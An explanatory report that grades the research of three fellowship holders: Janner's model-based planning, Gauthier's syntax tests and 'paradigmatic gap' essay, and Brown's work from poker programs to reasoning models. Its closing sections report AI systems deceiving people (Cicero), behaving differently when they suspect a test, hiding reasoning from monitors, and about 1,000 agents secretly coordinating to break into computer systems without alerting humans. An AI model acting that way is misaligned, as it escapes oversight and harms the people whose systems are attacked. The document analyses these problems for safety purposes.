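In this formula, r is the largest possible reward for a step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. p is how much the policy has changed since the robot collected its data, and m is the model's error. Longer runs shrink the first term in the brackets because the new policy gets more practice, but each extra step adds m to the second term. The first simulated step is therefore worth taking if m is smaller than p.

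An earlier version of their formula implied that k should be zero, meaning the robot would never use the model. They had assumed that a change of p in the policy could add 2p to the model's error, so each step added more error than it removed. Janner and colleagues then measured the error and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more data. This made short runs look worthwhile, but the argument for them now relied partly on measurements.

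In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot performed as well after 300,000 steps as it did after 3 million with a leading method that used no model. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit, 200-step runs did worse, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate to be useful. All the experiments were simulations, so they don't show how well the method works on real hardware.

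Other researchers have built on the method. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds a way to estimate where the model is reliable and adapts the practice runs accordingly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the approach to using an economic model only near conditions economists have observed.

Janner's second important method was for planning. A conventional planner searches for the actions that score highest under a learned model, and often finds ones that score highly only because the model is wrong. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) compares such plans to adversarial examples and presents Diffuser, a system that combines the model and the planner.

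Diffuser is a diffusion model, a type of program best known for generating images. Training adds noise to real examples and teaches a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and gradually remove it to produce a new example. Diffuser represents a plan like a picture, with one column for each moment, containing the robot's state and action. It works on all the columns together, so it avoids the chain of predictions in which errors compound.

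There are two ways to steer it. In a maze, the computer fixes the first column at the start and the last at the goal, and Diffuser fills in the middle. For other tasks, a second network predicts the total reward, and each round of cleaning nudges the plan towards a higher prediction. In symbols, the probability of producing a plan τ is proportional to

p(τ) · h(τ)

where p measures how realistic the plan is and h how well it meets the goal. Because the two are separate, a trained Diffuser can take on a new goal without retraining.

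The results in 2022 were strong on long or changing tasks, but not on standard ones:

| Test (average score) | Diffuser | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 |
| Mazes with a changing goal | 129.4 | 21.5 |
| Stacking and rearranging blocks | 54.4 | 8.1 |
| Simulated walking and running, learned from recorded data | 77.5 | 78.9 |

In the mazes, a score of 100 matches a reference expert. With the blocks, 100 is perfect, so Diffuser still failed often. At walking and running, it narrowly lost to an earlier system by Janner. When Janner and colleagues put Diffuser inside a conventional planner, it did no better than random, so the gain seems to have come from merging model and planner. Diffuser was also slow, although starting from the previous plan cut the computation to about a tenth with little loss in performance. Researchers were still developing diffusion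 planners in 2026, when *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* cited Diffuser alongside several successors.

Janner had published as an undergraduate, but both of these papers date from the fellowship, and both acknowledge fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. In his Berkeley thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), he also thanked Dewey and Olsson for pushing him to think about the larger impacts of his work. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, but this is still some of the best evidence that the programme influenced how a fellow thought.

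An influence on what Janner worked on is harder to see. He describes himself on his website as a researcher at OpenAI, working on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. The site lists no publications after 2023, so there is little public evidence of what he has done at OpenAI.

Janner's grade is **general** because he aimed to make systems learn faster and plan better. His work closest to safety seems to be *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), for which the bibliography dblp lists him as fourth of six authors. The paper is about keeping a learned controller close to situations covered by its training data, and would count as adjacent.

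### Gauthier: grammar in machines and brains

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Gauthier and his colleagues used these probabilities to test whether such models learn grammar or merely pick up common phrases. The tests measure surprisal, which is high when the model thought a word unlikely:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

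A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. In a simple example from *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021), a model that has learned subject-verb agreement should assign "sleeps" a lower surprisal than "sleep" after "The cat". Harder tests put a distracting word between the subject and the verb, as in "The cat that chased the dogs sleeps".

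*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) assembled 34 sets of such tests, 33 of them adapted from earlier research. Gauthier led the work on SyntaxGym, a website and set of tools that let linguists run the tests without training or setting up a model. Other researchers soon used the tests to compare model designs. *Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models with Incremental Parsing* (2020) found that a model that explicitly tracked sentence structure had the best average accuracy, but versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, which lacked that feature, beat it when they had more training text.

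Gauthier helped to expose a weakness in the tests, which is that a model's score depends partly on what it has just read. The tests usually present sentences on their own, whereas models learn from long passages. A 2023 study led by Koustuv Sinha, summarised on Gauthier's website, put other sentences in front of the test sentence. Correct sentences with the same structure significantly improved the models' judgements, incorrect ones made them significantly worse, and unrelated sentences made little difference.

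Gauthier also compared language models with the brain. Researchers had shown that numerical representations of words can predict brain activity as people read. In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) argued that such predictions reveal very little about what the brain represents unless researchers also specify which brain mechanisms use the information, and for what task. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) followed up on the point about tasks by training networks on different tasks and comparing each network with brain scans. The results narrowed down which models could best account for the brain data, but also suggested that these scans may be too coarse to reveal fine details of grammar.

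Since September 2023 Gauthier has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, in Edward Chang's laboratory, which studies the neural basis of speech. His 2025 papers are about how models trained on recorded speech represent sounds and the forms of words.

### Gauthier's "paradigmatic gap"

In 2018, Open Philanthropy held a short workshop on technical AI safety, where the new fellows met researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Gauthier wrote that the workshop had fundamentally changed his views on the subject. It also left him with doubts, and he described the first of them in the essay that Larks later singled out in a review of the year's AI safety research.

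The essay is about safety research on systems somewhat more powerful than those of the day, including work on how to specify a system's goals and how to keep it under control. Many researchers hoped this work would also help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier replied with a story about New York in the 1890s, when the city had more than 100,000 horses and their manure seriously threatened public health. A sensible planner would have worked on better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, bringing exhaust fumes and new kinds of accident that the planner could hardly have foreseen.

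AI might go the same way. Gauthier listed nine basic assumptions of machine learning that could change, including reinforcement learning, learning by gradients, and training a system before releasing it. He thought most of them would probably be obsolete within decades, though he admitted this was only an intuition. If so, researchers might be working on problems that will disappear, or finding solutions that work only with today's methods. He called this a "paradigmatic gap". His objection differs from the more common one, that powerful AI is too far away to worry about, because it would apply even if everyone agreed the work should start now.

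Eight years later, the assumptions have mostly held up. Developers still train neural networks using gradients before releasing them, and reinforcement learning has become more important. A few assumptions hold less well, because a single language model now handles a huge range of tasks that nobody specified in advance, and agents act by writing text and code, whose effects no designer could list beforehand.

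The problems have lasted too. Gauthier said the problem of specifying rewards at scale might disappear, but it is still a concern for language models. Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*, a profile of the researcher who led the creation of ChatGPT, lists his interests as including scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) and better written specifications of how models should behave.

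Gauthier's warning about solutions has held up better. Instructions in ordinary language are very different from the numerical rewards that researchers had in mind in 2018, and neither Raghunathan's early certificates nor Berkenkamp's guarantees transfer easily to a chatbot. But some solutions did carry over, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Researchers first developed it with simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

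Some readers of the essay's drafts had suggested that safety research might carry over in this way. Gauthier accepted this for the most philosophical work but doubted it for the rest. Someone named Aditi, presumably Raghunathan, suggested that safety research might itself bring about the change in methods. Gauthier thought that much of this research could just as well be called doing machine learning better, and that the safety label added nothing.

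The best reply to the essay is that the gap matters only if AI's methods change before dangerous systems arrive. Gauthier quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had suggested in 2016 that people might build AI as capable as humans without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Progress since 2018, on largely the same foundations, has made this much more plausible. Gauthier may still be right about the coming decades, but safety researchers can't count on having that long. Even if there were a 50% chance that the methods would change in time, work tied to today's methods would keep half its expected value, which could easily justify the work when few people are doing it.

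On his website, Gauthier wrote that the fellowship would support more interpretable and robust language systems, along with discussion of AI's short-term and long-term risks. The essay contributed to that discussion, but his research is **general** because it uses language models mainly to understand language and the brain. The study of how context affects grammar tests comes close to adjacent work on reliability, though its purpose was to find out what the models had learned.

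## How did Noam Brown's work lead from poker to reasoning models?

Brown received the fellowship as a poker researcher and now works on OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. The two subjects share the idea that a system can do much better if it spends longer on each decision.

### Why poker is harder than chess

A chess program can choose a move from the position on the board alone, but a poker program can't choose a bet from its cards alone, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponents believe. Opponents will fold to a heavy bet from a player who never bluffs, but they will often call the same bet, made with the same cards, from someone who bluffs all the time.

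In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) illustrated the problem with a coin game. Only the first player sees how the coin lands, and that player then sells it or plays on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin is heads and loses $0.50 if tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong.

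| Second player's guess | First player's best result with heads | First player's best result with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | $0.50, by selling | $1.00, by playing | $0.75 |
| Always tails | $1.00, by playing | −$0.50, by selling | $0.25 |
| Heads 25% of the time, tails 75% | $0.50, either way | −$0.50, either way | $0 |

The last row shows the best the second player can do. If tails sells for a profit and heads at a loss, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing game itself hasn't changed. The second player therefore has to consider the outcome of a sale even when no sale takes place.

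### Learning from regret

The standard way to find such strategies is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. A program plays against itself many times. For each action, it adds up how much better it would have done by taking that action instead of the one it took. This total is the action's regret, and the program chooses its next action by regret matching:

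probability of an action = its regret / sum of all positive regrets

Actions with negative regret get a probability of zero. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the first round, the program plays rock and its opponent plays paper:

| Action | Result against paper | Regret | Probability next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
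| Scissors | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The program now favours scissors. An opponent could exploit this by playing rock, but then the regret for paper would grow and the program would shift towards paper. If two programs keep adjusting like this, their strategies may keep changing from round to round, but each one's average strategy approaches an equal mix of the three actions, which no opponent can exploit.

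A poker hand involves many decisions, so the program keeps separate regrets for every situation it can tell apart. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the program played to reach it, which is why the regrets are called "counterfactual".

Others invented this method, but Brown helped make it faster. In 2019, for instance, he and Sandholm sped it up by giving less weight to the earliest rounds, when the program plays badly.

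### Libratus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a computer to store a regret for each. Researchers therefore solved a smaller version of the game, such as one that allowed only certain bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm called the resulting strategy a blueprint. Libratus followed its blueprint early in a hand, then calculated a more detailed strategy in real time for the rest of the hand.

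Earlier programs treated an unfamiliar bet as if it were a similar one in the blueprint. Libratus instead added the actual bet to the game and solved the situation again. It could do this repeatedly as the hand went on, which is what "nested" means in the paper's title.

Re-solving can make a strategy worse if it assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the blueprint for the coin game has the first player play on 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. When the first player plays on, the coin is heads 60% of the time, so under that assumption the second player should always guess heads. But an opponent who ignores the blueprint can play on only with tails and win $1 every time.

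A safe method prevents this. While re-solving, the computer gives the imaginary opponent the extra option of leaving with whatever they could have won against the blueprint. The new strategy must hold the opponent to that amount or less, whatever cards they have. Other researchers had invented this technique, and Brown and Sandholm improved it by also counting what the opponent had given up earlier, such as a profitable sale. "Safe" in the title means that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint, and does not refer to AI safety.

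In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Brown (2026) recalled in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, had lost an 80,000-hand match in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The Libratus match took place 16 months before the award, so the fellowship could not have contributed to the win.

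### Pluribus and Cicero

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. They published it in 2019, during the fellowship, while Brown was also working at Facebook's AI laboratory. The mathematics behind Libratus does not guarantee against losing when there are more than two players, so only a test could show whether the approach still worked.

Searching to the end of each hand would have taken too long with so many players, so Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and allowed for four styles each opponent might use after that. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on a single server and cost less than $150 at cloud prices.

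Brown and Sandholm first tested Pluribus by having one copy play 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Then two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which could not collude. Pluribus won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both results are about two standard errors above zero, so Pluribus was very probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

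Cicero, which came out in 2022, after Brown's PhD, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. A program that learned only by playing itself could develop habits that human allies would find baffling, so Cicero's planning stayed close to how people play.

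One part of Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do, and chose moves for Cicero and for the person it was talking to. A language model then wrote messages to bring about those moves, such as an offer of support in exchange for leaving a border alone. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games with 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The developers had trained it to write messages that matched its plans. But it could change those plans after making a promise, and Peter Park and colleagues later argued from its game records that it had also planned some deceptions in advance. This suggests that training a system to be honest may not be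 enough to prevent it from deceiving people.

### From poker to o1

Before 2017, poker researchers had competed mainly by training ever larger strategies, and their programs acted almost instantly during play. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This thinking is called test-time compute, the computation a system uses when it answers a question rather than when it is trained. Brown's figure comes from one kind of game and may not hold elsewhere, but there is similar evidence from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it searched ahead during play.

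Language models had no general way to use extra time. Researchers could ask a model the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. According to Brown's lecture, this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the score stopped improving before 100 attempts.

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. It could try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. o1 carried over Brown's idea from poker, but apparently without his algorithms. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but nothing suggests that it used regret minimisation or anything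 like Libratus's re-solving.

OpenAI then extended the thinking time. Brown said in his lecture that o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems for hours. That model solved five of the six problems. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu did the work in two months with general-purpose reinforcement learning, and the model responded that it couldn't solve the sixth problem.

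A single chain of thought eventually takes too long, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes. In Patel's September 2026 interview, *Noam Brown*, Brown described running many agents at once as a way around this. In some tests, four agents finished a task in half the time for twice the total cost. Mathematics is easy to divide between agents, but Brown doubted that 10,000 of them would be much help in writing a novel.

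That month, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Patel estimated that this much thinking would take one person 4,000 years of full-time work.

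### How much of this was Brown's?

Only two people, Brown and his supervisor, built Libratus and Pluribus, so Brown clearly did a large share of the work. More than 20 people built Cicero. TEDAI, a conference organiser, describes Brown as a co-developer in its biography *Noam Brown*.

Credit for o1 is harder to divide. Brown joined OpenAI in the summer of 2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dated the first convincing results on reasoning models to the middle of that year, in a project called RLSlow. By this account, the project was already going well at about the time Brown arrived. Brown was an important early member of the o1 team and probably the model's best-known advocate, but OpenAI listed him as one of about 20 foundational contributors.

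Brown also plays down his current speciality, the use of multiple agents. *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (林, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reported that he gave it less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof and thought most of the credit belonged to the underlying model. Brown was still at OpenAI in late November 2026, when Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reported his advice to promising students.

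### Are reasoning models good for safety?

The main argument against reasoning models is that they made AI much more capable in a short time, which leaves less time to solve the safety problems. They also make dangerous abilities harder to measure. Brown pointed out in the lecture that safety tests usually use less than $100 of computation, while a government determined to misuse a model could spend $10 million. A model may therefore look harmless in a test but be dangerous when someone spends more on running it. Brown suggested that testers measure how performance rises with spending and project the trend. That won't help much with agents that run for a month, since the only sure way to find out what they will do is to run them that long.

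Brown also saw an advantage in this, because if an ability costs $1 million to produce today and $100 next year, an expensive test now gives people a year's warning. But the warning is useful only if somebody pays for the test and acts on the result.

Reasoning models can also think about rules before they answer. OpenAI trained o1 to do this, and reported that an early version scored 84 out of 100 on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), compared with 22 for GPT-4o. But a model that can reason about rules can also reason about whether it is being tested. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, another Chinese account of the 2026 interview, gives an example from Brown. Researchers left the answers to a mathematics problem in a folder, and models avoided looking because they recognised a trap. The test therefore showed little about what they would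 do if they thought nobody was watching.

The best safety argument for reasoning models is that people can read their reasoning. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check it for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their many co-authors came from rival companies and safety organisations, and included Pachocki.

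OpenAI researchers tested how well this works in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They scored each monitor by multiplying two numbers:

score = share of bad behaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad behaviour and clears 80% of the good scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given the model's reasoning did better than those given only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. So in 2025 more test-time compute seemed to improve safety as well as performance.

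The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI's tests found that its Astra model was harder to monitor than earlier ones, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offered some reasons. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which made reasoning models possible, can also make them better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.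 Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal bad intentions that actions alone would not. But a chain of thought that shows no bad intentions is weak evidence that a model is safe, and that evidence is likely to become weaker.

### Brown's views on safety

Brown discussed these problems publicly in a 2025 talk, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, in which he presented slides by Stephen McAleer, who couldn't attend, and said where he disagreed. McAleer thought reasoning models posed a different kind of alignment problem from earlier models, while Brown thought they made familiar problems worse, such as models finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task.

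McAleer also expected advanced models to outwit weaker ones that monitored them. Brown was more hopeful, because checking work is often easier than doing it. They agreed that a little alignment training at the end would not be enough, since a model might behave well only in situations that resembled that training.

By September 2026, Brown sounded more worried. 林 reported that he called readable reasoning a gift, but warned that whenever developers penalise a model for what it writes, they also pressure it to hide its thoughts. He saw signs that monitoring was already becoming less effective, and said there was little time to fix this.

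The interview also covered an incident directly related to Brown's research. About 1,000 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and cooperated in breaking into computer systems. None of the agents alerted a human, and nobody had switched on the monitoring of their reasoning. According to 许, Brown suspected that the agents cooperated because OpenAI had rewarded agents for working together in earlier training. "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI," Brown told Patel.

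Brown blamed the model's goals, not the use of many agents. He also defended training agents to cooperate, because the alternative might be training them to deceive one another, and because 1,000 agents with the same goals present one alignment problem instead of 1,000. This is reasonable if developers can solve that one problem, but if they can't, cooperation makes the failure much bigger. Brown acknowledged that people at OpenAI disagree about the policy.

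### Funding and grade

The fellowship was one of several sources of support for Brown's doctoral research. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office funded the Carnegie Mellon work, and Facebook paid the professionals who played Pluribus. In the 2019 paper on faster regret minimisation, Brown acknowledged fellowships from Open Philanthropy and Tencent, the Chinese technology company.

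Brown's research is graded **general** because its goals were to win games and, with the reasoning models, to solve harder problems. Readable reasoning has become an important safety tool, but it was a by-product of making models more capable. Brown's warnings about weak safety tests and hidden reasoning fit the fellowship's interest in the large-scale impacts of AI better than his research does, but he gave them mostly in talks and interviews, which the grade doesn't cover.
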